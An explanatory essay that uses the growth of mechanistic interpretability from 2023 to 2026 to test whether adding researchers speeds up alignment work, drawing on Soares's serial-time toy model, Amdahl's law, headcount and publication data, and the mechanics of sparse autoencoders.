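# Does the growth of mechanistic interpretability show that alignment research can be sped up by adding people?

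## What is the serial-time view, and what is mechanistic interpretability?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Anyone who funds the field's growth will want to know how much sooner the work would finish if, for example, the number of researchers doubled.

How much adding people speeds up research depends on the kind of work. Parallelizable research can be divided among many people who work at the same time and combine their results afterwards. In serial research, the steps depend on one another, so adding people does not shorten it much. The serial-time view is the claim that serial research, rather than the number of researchers, limits progress on alignment. People who hold this view care most about serial time (the calendar years available for research) and much less about total person-years.

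Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of alignment research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the numbers inside it. It grew quickly between 2023 and 2025. If the serial-time view is right, that growth should have sped up some parts of the work and left others about as slow as before, so the field is a rough test of the view.

### Four chunks of 25 years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, briefly stated the view in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering a defence he kept hearing from people who make AI systems more capable, that their research does good on balance because it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. He thought that in most such cases the research does harm, and he used a toy model to explain why.

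Suppose that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 five-year chunks that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares found it more realistic to picture 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which gives the same 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

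If AGI is 26 years away, four people who start on the long chunks today will finish in year 25, with a year to spare. If AGI arrives in 24 years instead, every long chunk will still need another year of work. Hiring another thousand people would not help, because adding researchers to a long chunk does not shorten it. Soares called the loss of those two years "a death sentence", even if losing them had somehow gotten all 900 person-years of the parallelizable work done.

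This result holds only if the four long chunks run in parallel. If they ran one after another, they would take a century, and alignment would fail whether AGI was 24 or 26 years away.

Soares did not work out where extra people stop helping, but his numbers imply a limit of forty. Ten competent researchers would need 100 years for the whole job, twenty would need 50, and forty would need 25. With forty, four would work on the long chunks and the other thirty-six would each complete five of the short ones, leaving nothing useful for a forty-first to do. An observer who watched this imaginary field grow from ten people to twenty, and then to forty, would see its speed double each time and would have no warning that the next doubling of people would not make it any faster.

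One commenter under Soares's post restated the idea as a chain of three stages. Each stage takes at least five years and can't start until the one before it is finished, so the whole chain takes at least fifteen years. If a project shortens the current stage from eight years to seven but also brings AGI forward from year 16 to year 14, AGI arrives before the work can be finished. In this version the waiting happens between stages as well as inside them, which is probably closer to what most people picture when they hear "serial".

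Soares appealed to the history of science to explain why some research might take 25 years regardless of staffing. He thought it very hard to get something like Einstein's general relativity, or Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher withdraws for several years to rebuild the concepts. He also thought technical fields often grow up around framings that are subtly bad. The next generation learns enough of the field to see the problem clearly, is young enough to find a new angle on it, and replaces the framing. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, and Soares thought even 25 was optimistic.

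He treated two different mechanisms as one. In the first, a person needs years of connected thought. In the second, which is slower, a field has to wait for its students to grow up. Neither quite shows that adding people is useless, since a bigger field also has more people who might withdraw and come back with the right concepts. In the toy model, though, they can't come back early.

Soares presented the argument for adding people through a hypothetical AI developer. The developer says that when AGI is close, few calendar years may be left but a great many researcher-years will be available, because the best minds will want to work on alignment once they have a misaligned artificial mind in front of them, and there will be money to fund the work. Soares doubted this forecast, but his main reply was that even if it came true, the developer's plan would work only if alignment needs little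 serial research.

### Which work he thought was serial

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable work was a kind of interpretability, which he called "AI psychologizing", so he was not predicting that interpretability cannot scale. If developers managed to build fairly comprehensible minds and had good tools for looking inside them, enough people could study such a mind and work out what it is thinking and how. He doubted that humanity would get that far, but if it did, he could imagine most of the person-years in alignment going into this work.

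His clearest example of serial work was research that needs a theoretical understanding of minds or of optimization, or just the right concepts for thinking about minds. He thought much of the alignment research of 2022 fell between serial work and work that many people can share. His rule of thumb was that more people can share a piece of work the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, and that work is more serial the more it needs a good conceptual framework.

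By this rule, some interpretability research can be done in parallel and some may have to be done serially. Many people can use a good tool at once, but somebody has to find the concepts that make it good, and that part may be slow. A commenter under the post made nearly this point. The commenter had taken Soares to mean that Anthropic's papers on the inner workings of language models mostly speed up parallelizable research (Anthropic makes the Claude models). The commenter suggested that parts of interpretability may need to happen serially, such as working out how best to interpret transformers (the network design behind today's language models) and how to formalize interpretability.

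### What the commenters objected to

Another commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics or theoretical work, which is "almost uniquely serial among human activities". The commenter argued that engineering parallelizes much better, citing how technology speeds up in wartime. The reply was that the examples were chosen deliberately, because nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve even in principle, so it is very far from a well-specified engineering problem. The reply added that once somebody has invented the framework, an enormous number of engineers can implement it, improve it in small steps and aim at agreed metrics.

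This seems a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that alignment is serial only until it has a framework, and parallelizable afterwards. Whether more people will help a particular branch then depends on whether that branch has a framework yet, and we can't settle that from the history of general relativity.

A commenter who found the toy model confusing also made the smaller, correct point that the four long chunks can run in parallel too, over 25 years, and that the short ones still take at least five years. All the work in the model can be done in parallel up to some limit, so the useful question is how much a given increase in headcount speeds up a given kind of work.

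It is also hard to tell serial work from parallelizable work in advance. One comment under Soares's post argued that putting serial work first makes sense only for someone who knows beforehand which work is serial, and that much of the work that ended up in the serial bottleneck had looked parallelizable at the start. It added that institutions may fail to put enough researchers on the parallelizable part, in which case humanity loses even though the serial work gets done. The first objection makes the view hard to test. If nobody can label a problem until it has turned out slow, a defender of the view can call every slow problem serial after the fact.

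Another reader was persuaded, but only for worlds where success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. Perhaps a rough craft is enough for systems up to some level of ability. Developers could then use each generation of aligned systems to help align the next, provided the craft always stays ahead of the capabilities. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". The toy model's arithmetic could still be correct, but its four long chunks of work would not be needed.

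Some people have accepted the problem and looked for ways around it. A later forum thread, *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, collected suggestions. Brendan Long suggested relieving researchers of every unnecessary task, such as mowing the lawn and cooking meals. This would presumably help, but it is a concession to the serial-time view, because the extra people would do none of the thinking.

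### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite attitude to headcount in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models, and he asked more people to help interpretability win it.

Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years earlier. Anthropic's own goal was to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which meant doing in about two years something close to what he expected to take 5 to 10.

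Amodei proposed adding people as one way to close the gap. He urged other AI companies, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability. He told academics and independent researchers that the field needed many more of them, and that many parts of it don't require a huge computing budget. He suggested that neuroscientists in particular consider switching, since data from artificial networks are much easier to collect than data from brains. He wrote that it was an ideal time to join because recent results had "opened up many directions in parallel".

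He runs a company that was hiring for this work, and the essay mentions the openings, so he may be somewhat too enthusiastic. But he also invited his competitors to do the same thing, which suggests the essay wasn't only a recruiting pitch.

Amodei also took calendar time into account. He wanted export controls on chips partly because they might give the United States and its allies a lead of a year or two over China, and they could use some of that time to let interpretability mature. He thought a year or two could determine whether a working scanner exists when it matters. Soares could agree with that. They disagree about whether adding people can substitute for years, and here Amodei assumed more than he argued. Having many open directions is a good reason to hire if the remaining work consists of following them, but a weaker reason if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.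 By his own account, the field had been stuck in that way not long before, when a phenomenon called superposition "blocked progress for a while". Understanding that obstacle requires knowing what interpretability researchers study.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called the layer's activation, and each position in that list is roughly what people call a neuron. Training sets another group of numbers, the weights, which determine how one layer's activation turns into the next. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what any position in an activation means.

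Early work on networks that recognise images supported the hope that each neuron stands for one thing. Amodei recounts that researchers found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. They could also see how these were connected. The car neuron became active when wheel neurons were active at the bottom of the possible car and other visual signals were consistent with a car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found a few neurons that made sense, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

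The usual explanation is that the neuron is the wrong unit, so researchers talk about features instead. A feature is a unit of meaning that a network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in its activations, though researchers dispute the definition. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

An example with very small numbers shows how this can work. Let an activation have just two numbers, so that it is a point on a sheet of paper, and let the network need three features: Texas, jazz and apology. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. So spread three arrows evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

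- Texas points to (1, 0)
- jazz points to (−0.5, 0.87)
- apology points to (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their arrows. You can read off how much of a feature is present by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, position by position, then adding the two products and treating a negative sum as zero.

| Features present | Activation | Texas reading | Jazz reading | Apology reading |
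|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jazz | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Texas and jazz | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present at a time, the readings are perfect, and the network has fitted three features into two numbers. When two are present, each reading is half its proper strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare. If each of these three appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more will appear together in about three inputs out of ten thousand, which is rare enough for the errors to be tolerable.

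The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The first number is 1 for Texas and −0.5 for both jazz and apology, so a researcher who watches only that neuron sees it react to all three subjects. This happens because each subject corresponds to an arrow, and the arrows do not line up with the positions in the list.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

The example gives the arrows, but in a real network the researcher has only a large set of activations and must find the arrows from those, without knowing how many there are. Even knowing the arrows does not fully determine which features an activation contains. The point (0.5, 0.87) could be one part Texas plus one part jazz, or two parts Texas, two parts jazz and one part apology. If features are rare, the combination that uses fewer of them is the better guess.

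A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds on that guess. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent rather than a feature, because the SAE produces it and it may not correspond to a feature that the original network uses.

According to Amodei, Anthropic and others began in parallel to use SAEs, an existing technique from signal processing, and found units that were much cleaner than neurons. Amodei calls these units features, though strictly they are latents. One responded to "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating", and another to genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts,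 and 30 million is about 3 percent of a billion. There were too many latents to examine by hand, so Anthropic had an AI system examine them and describe what they mean. Researchers can also turn a latent up or down and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

To explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, researchers need more than a list of concepts, so they look for circuits. A circuit is the part of a network, including its connections, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, and then Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. When he wrote his essay, Anthropic had manually found only a small number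 of circuits. It expected a single model to contain millions and was working on ways to automate the search.

Anthropic's Chris Olah, who led much of the early work, wanted to begin with small parts whose workings researchers can check, and to build upwards from there. This is slower than picking a concept one cares about, such as deception, and testing whether something in the network tracks it. But *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains how such a test can mislead. Suppose a researcher expects an image network to contain a dog-head detector and tests a layer for one. The test may succeed even if the layer has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well. Researchers therefore tend to find evidence for a plausible guess about a network whether or not it is true.

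Parts of Olah's note read like a description of serial research by someone doing it. He hoped to find larger structures in language models, something like the organs of a body, and families of related features that would make millions of features manageable. He also hoped that a complete set of features might one day support claims as strong as "a model will never lie", though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. But superposition blocked nearly all of this. It had made larger structures much harder to find in language models than in image models, and he wrote of exciting directions that had to wait until someone resolved it.

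He also called the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it had not yet settled on its basic concepts, and thought that researchers in such a field do better to follow their own tastes than to reason backwards from safety goals. This advice suits a large group because many people can pursue different hunches in parallel, even when they cannot divide up the work of reaching the insight they are searching for.

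Whether many researchers' findings would add up depends partly on the networks they study. If the same features and circuits appear in many models, which Olah calls universality, what one group learns about one model helps other groups understand theirs. Otherwise, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah thought universality was likely to hold to at least some extent, and his best evidence came from image models.

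## How could the field's growth test the view, and how large was it?

Many people joined mechanistic interpretability within about three years, so we can compare the field's progress before and after to estimate how much extra researchers help. This is a natural experiment, meaning a change that nobody arranged as a test but that is large enough to learn from. Measuring the effect directly would require two identical research fields and doubling the staff of only one. To know whether a result is surprising, we first need to know how much a given number of newcomers should speed up progress under each view.

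### Two models of adding people

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors, and it applies to people too. Let p be the share of a job that people can divide among themselves, and let N be the number of people. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as it ever did. Compared with one person working alone,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

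Suppose a job takes one person 100 months, and 90 of those months are work that others can share, so p = 0.9. Ten people need 10 months for the serial part and 9 for the rest, which makes them 5.3 times as fast as one person. A hundred people need 10.9 months. A million people still need slightly more than 10, so adding people can't speed up the job more than 10 times. In Soares's toy model, 900 of the 1,000 person-years could likewise be shared, but the limit was 40 rather than 10, only because he let the four long chunks run side by side.

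Instead, economists who model technological progress usually treat research speed as proportional to headcount raised to the power λ, the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling headcount doubles speed, and if λ is 0, extra people add nothing. If λ is 0.5, doubling headcount raises speed by 41 percent, and doubling speed takes four times the people.

| People | Speed-up under Amdahl's law, p = 0.9 | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 |
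|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 81 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 100 |

With these values, Amdahl's law predicts a larger speedup than the model with λ at 0.5 for any team of fewer than 81 people, and a smaller one for any larger team. The two predictions are equal at 81, so comparing a team of that size with a single researcher could not show which model was right. But the predicted benefit of adding more people differs sharply. Doubling the team to 162 would make it 5 percent faster under Amdahl's law and 41 percent faster under the other model.

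*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) offers an explanation of why λ is usually below 1. Trammell, who heads economics at the research institute Epoch AI, compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, land and machines can at least double its output by repeating what it already does. If two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is nearly worthless. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can find different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

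Trammell does not trust the research function for very large increases, because with any λ above zero, it implies that enough people could make progress as fast as you like. In his example, a factory that makes robots wants to become more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't have doubled its productivity ten minutes later, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He proposes that there is a ceiling at any given time on how many researchers can be useful, and that it depends on "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people divide, coordinate and integrate their work. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at once.

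This makes a stronger case for hiring than Amdahl's law with a fixed p, because the ceiling can move. It also complicates the test. Suppose a field's tools let it make good use of 50 people, and it employs 100. The second 50 will seem useless until somebody builds better tools, and then hiring them will seem to have been wise.

Trammell also thinks that a lack of researchers and other research inputs has usually held technology back more than limits on parallel work have. If that's right, the serial-time view requires alignment to be an unusual case. Soares's defenders would accept that it is, since they think alignment is unusually far from being a well-specified problem.

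### Why λ is hard to measure

If a field doubles its staff and its speed stays the same, λ could be 0. It could also be 0.5, if the remaining problems are 41 percent harder than the ones already solved, which would cancel the gain from the added staff. Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so the research function normally has a second term for this difficulty. Anyone estimating λ from historical data has to separate the effect of staffing from the effect of harder problems.

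Trammell suggests avoiding this problem with a controlled experiment. Researchers would give the same well-defined task, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. Every group would start from the same point, so none would face harder problems than the others at the outset. Researchers could also see when additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

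I think this experiment would be a good way to learn about engineering, but we would learn less from it about the work Soares calls serial. It suits tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as progress, and people in a field that is still looking for its basic concepts don't agree on that. Trammell writes that how fast the ceiling on parallel work rises "has barely been studied". A λ estimated from the history of whole industries would also be a poor guide to a new field of a hundred or so people, so it is safer to try a range of values and see which conclusions hold.

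### What each view predicts

If the serial-time view is right, doubling the number of interpretability researchers should produce better tools, larger experiments and many more papers, because people can divide that work. Progress on foundational questions about whether the field has the right concepts, such as what a feature is or what counts as an explanation, should continue at about the same pace as before. If the view is wrong, that progress should speed up too, though perhaps by less than the applied work.

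Both views therefore predict more papers and more tools, so a rise in either measures the size of the influx but isn't evidence for one view over the other.

The difference should show up in how long foundational questions take to answer. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the field doubled overnight at the start of 2023 and an observer checks on it at the end of 2025. It shows how many years a question would take to answer with the newcomers, given how many it would have taken without them.

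| Years needed at the old pace | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 25 | 25 | 21 | 17.7 | 12.5 |

Within three years, researchers answer the two-year question whatever λ is. Even if λ is 1, they don't answer the ten-year question or the 25-year question, which is as long as one of Soares's chunks. Only the four-year question distinguishes the views, because researchers answer it within three years only if λ is above about 0.42. The field actually grew gradually, which makes the differences even smaller.

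Before we call a deep question serial because it was still open in 2025, we need some reason to think that it was only a few years from an answer when the newcomers came, or some way to see whether partial progress got faster. The opposite mistake is to credit newcomers with an answer that would have come just as soon without them.

The serial-time view would be hard to defend if a conceptual question that had been stuck for years was settled soon after the influx, especially if the answer combined the work of many people. If a large share of the newcomers worked on such a question and progress was no faster than before, the opposing view would be hard to defend. But if nearly all of them chose applied work, the foundational questions would stay open under either view, and we would learn how researchers choose topics rather than how well the work divides.

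The test also needs a list of foundational questions written before most of the field's growth, so that no one can call questions serial just because they turned out to be slow. Olah's 2023 note comes close to being such a list. It covers superposition, larger structures in language models and universality.

### How many people joined

Technical AI safety, the wider field that includes interpretability, had about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in September 2025. One person estimated both figures. For the later one, they listed 70 organisations, visited their websites and judged how many people worked at each. In 2022 the same person fitted a curve to the field's growth and projected 484 people by 2025. The new list has 620 people at organisations that are still active, so the field grew faster than projected, unless the new list is more thorough.

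The list categorises ten organisations as interpretability groups, with 122 staff in total. Three of them began before 2023 and have 57 staff, including 40 at Anthropic. The other seven have 65, and the largest are the start-up Goodfire with 29 and the research lab Transluce with 15. The list gives only one staff figure for each organisation, so it doesn't show how interpretability grew from year to year. But unless the three older groups have shrunk since 2022, the ten organisations together have more than doubled in size since then.

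The two models give different speed-ups for a group of 122 people compared with one of 57. With λ at 1, the larger group works 2.1 times as fast, and with λ at 0.5 it works 46 percent faster. Under Amdahl's law with p at 0.9, it works only 8 percent faster, because 57 people already achieve most of the available speed-up. Nobody could detect an 8 percent gain in the history of a research field, so a field where 90 percent of the work is parallelizable could double in size and still look as if none of it were.

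The figure of 122 is unreliable. It includes all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, though the company also does other safety research. It leaves out all 30 of Google DeepMind's people, some of whom work on interpretability, because the list puts them in a miscellaneous category. It also leaves out most academics. An academic who works on technical safety objected, and the list's author agreed, that the list counts people at AI safety organisations and that many others do the same research without using that label.

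Conference papers suggest that the academic was right. A project that used a language model to sort papers by topic also checked the safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019 it found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers at the main conferences. In 2026 it found one for only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it could retrieve. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, too few to explain the change. Most of the recent growth seems to have come from people whom a staff count of safety organisations would leave out.

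Grant totals are also a poor measure of the field's size. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a collection of events, grants and paper counts that runs to June 2026, contains only about $1 million in individual grants specifically for interpretability. Goodfire alone raised $50 million from investors. Most people in the field are evidently paid by companies, universities or grants with broader labels.

### How many papers they wrote

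The project that sorted papers by topic covered all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model classified each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
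| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

From 2023 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew 7.4-fold, while the total number of accepted papers nearly doubled. In 2023, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness (defending models against inputs designed to fool them) as the largest safety topic. It was also the largest over the whole period, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers.

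We can roughly date the papers in that total, even though it isn't broken down by year. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers on all topics from 2019 to 2022, and 101 more in 2023. Even if all 215 were about interpretability, the other 442 of the 657 papers would date from 2024 or later, so at least two-thirds of this work is very recent.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a yearly count of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference. The count includes preprints whose title or abstract mentions mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing (training a small classifier to check whether a network's activations contain some piece of information). There were about 34 in 2020, 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. The 2025 count equals the conference total for all years by coincidence.

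These preprints multiplied by about 19 between 2020 and 2025. Over the same years, submissions to NeurIPS multiplied by only 2.3, from 9,467 to 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so the growth of machine learning explains a small part of interpretability's growth. The growth of AI safety explains much more, because interpretability grew only somewhat faster than safety research as a whole between 2023 and 2025. Interpretability preprints multiplied by 5.3 in that period, while all safety preprints counted in the *Genealogy* multiplied by 4.3, from 890 to 3,813.

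A keyword count also depends on the words researchers use. The first version of this count included the bare word "interpretability" as a search term, which brought in a lot of general machine learning work, and removing it cut the total severalfold. The count also misses anyone who did the same research in 2020 but called it something else. The *Genealogy* warns readers to trust the shape of such curves rather than the exact numbers, which seems right.

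Whichever count we use, the number of papers grew much faster than the number of staff. One explanation is that the staff count omits most of the people doing the research. Another is that researchers changed where they published. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared it would help AI developers build dangerous capabilities. A researcher who wrote three forum posts a year and then began submitting that work to conferences would have added three papers a year to the count without doing more research.

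### Three workshops in two years

Submissions to the field's own workshop show its growth most directly. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, at ICML in 2024, received 143 submissions. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, called the event a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy. The second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, received 320 submissions and attracted more than 600 attendees, according to its organisers' proposal for a third (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). The third, at ICML in July 2026, received 801.

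The last jump took only seven months, and nobody can train researchers that quickly, so it should not be read as a jump in the number of people. The workshop's programme chairs suspected AI-written submissions, because they had often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed, despite being experts in the subject. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) ran every submission through software that detects AI-written text.

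The software flagged much more text as AI-generated in 2026 than in earlier years. It measures only how the writing sounds, so it can't show whether a person did the research. But authorship changed too. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from about 6 percent to 19 percent, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers contained more AI-generated text than average.

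By these percentages, there were about 13 solo papers in 2024 and about 190 in 2026, so solo papers account for a little over a quarter of the increase. Without them, submissions would still have grown from about 130 to about 610. So the workshop did attract many more teams, unless AI tools also account for much of the growth in joint papers, which Arditi and colleagues did not try to estimate.

Over 90 percent of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged for AI use, while the rejected papers had the most flagged text. The chairs also rejected 59 submissions before review because they had incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. Tools that make it almost effortless to produce a paper had greatly increased the number of papers, and reviewers had to spend their time finding the good ones. This matters for the serial-time view because a field can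 grow in this way while getting slower at its most important work.

We also can't add the workshop's submissions to the conference papers, because the same paper may appear in several counts. The call for papers for the third workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), invited work that ICML had already accepted and work that NeurIPS was still reviewing.

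The fairest workshop figure for 2023 to 2025 is the rise from 143 to 320 over about a year and a half. This rise is much closer to the growth in staff than to the growth in papers.

### Who counts as mechanistic

Some of the field's growth came from existing interpretability researchers who began to use its name. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrowest technical sense, a study has to find causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output. In a looser technical sense, any study of a network's weights or activations qualifies. The other two meanings concern the people doing the research. The term can refer to any work from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, or to all interpretability research, especially on language models.

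The last meaning caught on because another community already existed. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016 and had held their own interpretability workshop since 2018. Olah introduced the new term in 2020 for work on image networks, where it marked a real difference from the popular methods of the time, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a network's answer. When his followers turned to language models, others were already pursuing much the same aims with much the same methods.

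At first, the older community complained that newcomers ignored its papers and reinvented its tools. But the newcomers had energy, money and eager students, and many established researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who describe this shift, write as members of the older community.

If someone had been studying language models since 2018 and adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" in 2024, a count based on labels would wrongly include them as a newcomer. Such a count understates how many people the field had at the start and so overstates its growth. A failure to speed up would then be weaker evidence against the idea that more people help, because fewer people were added than the count suggests.

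The complaints about reinvention are also evidence about λ. Trammell expects λ to be below 1 because duplicate discoveries are worth little, and in this field two groups of researchers made some of the same discoveries a few years apart. The duplication extended to arguments about method. Critics had warned for years that a probe can find information in a network that the network does not use, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders inherit many of the same problems. Some of this duplication was avoidable, though, because the older papers were available to anyone who looked. Avoidable duplication lowers the λ that the field achieved, but it does not show that the work itself was hard to divide.

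### What else changed at the same time

The experiment has no control group. The ideal control would be a second interpretability field that stayed at its 2022 size, whose progress by 2025 we could compare with the real field's. Other branches of AI safety can't serve as a control, because most of them were also growing and they were working on different problems.

As the field added people, researchers also got more computing power and better models to study. They got AI assistants too, which Arditi and colleagues describe as perhaps useful for discussing ideas in 2023 and 2024, and later as able to write and run experiments. If work on some topic went twice as fast in 2025 as in 2022, the added people may explain only part of the speedup.

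A headcount also gives every researcher equal weight. Many of the people who entered mechanistic interpretability came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, often because they were worried about AI risk. A first-year researcher usually gets less done than an experienced one and takes up some of the experienced one's time. If we count each of the 65 people at the newer organisations as half a researcher, the group grew from 57 to about 90 rather than to 122. That estimate is probably too low, because some of the newer organisations employ experienced people. Newcomers can also bring perspectives that the field lacks. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because copies of one mind share its biases.

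Growth may also be both a cause and a result of progress. Promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 set off a rush of follow-up work, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. People joined because the topic was already progressing, and when it kept progressing, their arrival looked like the reason. A stuck question attracts fewer people and then stays stuck. This would make applied work look more parallelizable than it is and foundational work look more serial, even if λ were the same for both.

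The best available way to separate the effect of added people from other changes is to compare different kinds of work within interpretability. Tool-building and foundational work went on in the same years, in a field with the same new students and the same popularity, so a change that affected both equally can't explain a difference between them. But some changes affected them unequally. A larger computing budget lets a team train a larger sparse autoencoder, but it helps much less with deciding what "feature" should mean. More computing power alone could therefore have made applied work progress faster than foundational work, as the serial-time view predicts, even if nobody had joined the field.

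## What did more researchers speed up in work on sparse autoencoders?

Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seems to be the best evidence that adding people helps. In autumn 2023, researchers showed that SAEs could find readable units in very small language models. By the following summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and researchers could choose among three improved designs. Whether more people made this happen sooner depends on which steps had to wait for earlier ones. To work that out, we need to know how SAEs work.

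### How researchers train an SAE

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They recorded how the neurons responded to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each response, called an activation, was a list of 512 numbers. They then trained SAEs of many sizes to rewrite these lists. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

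The encoder, the first half of the SAE, multiplies the activation by a 4,096 × 512 grid of weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives one number per latent. It then replaces every negative number with zero, an operation called ReLU. After training, nearly all 4,096 numbers are zero for any given token. The few nonzero numbers show which latents are active and how strongly.

The second half, the decoder, holds one arrow for each latent, and each arrow is a list of 512 numbers. It multiplies every active latent's arrow by that latent's value and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activation. If x is the activation, f the list of latents and x̂ the reconstruction, then

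f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are the grids of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the constants. An SAE of this size has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers. They start out more or less random, so the first reconstructions are poor. Training changes them little by little to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the latents' values)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose its weight, α. A higher α leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps with 8,192 activations per step, about 8 billion in all.

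In the earlier example with arrows for Texas, jazz and apology, two combinations produced the same point. Both have zero error, but the penalty is 2α for one part Texas plus one part jazz and 5α for the combination that uses all three, so training favours the simpler one.

The arrows have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every latent and double the length of every arrow, which would halve the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

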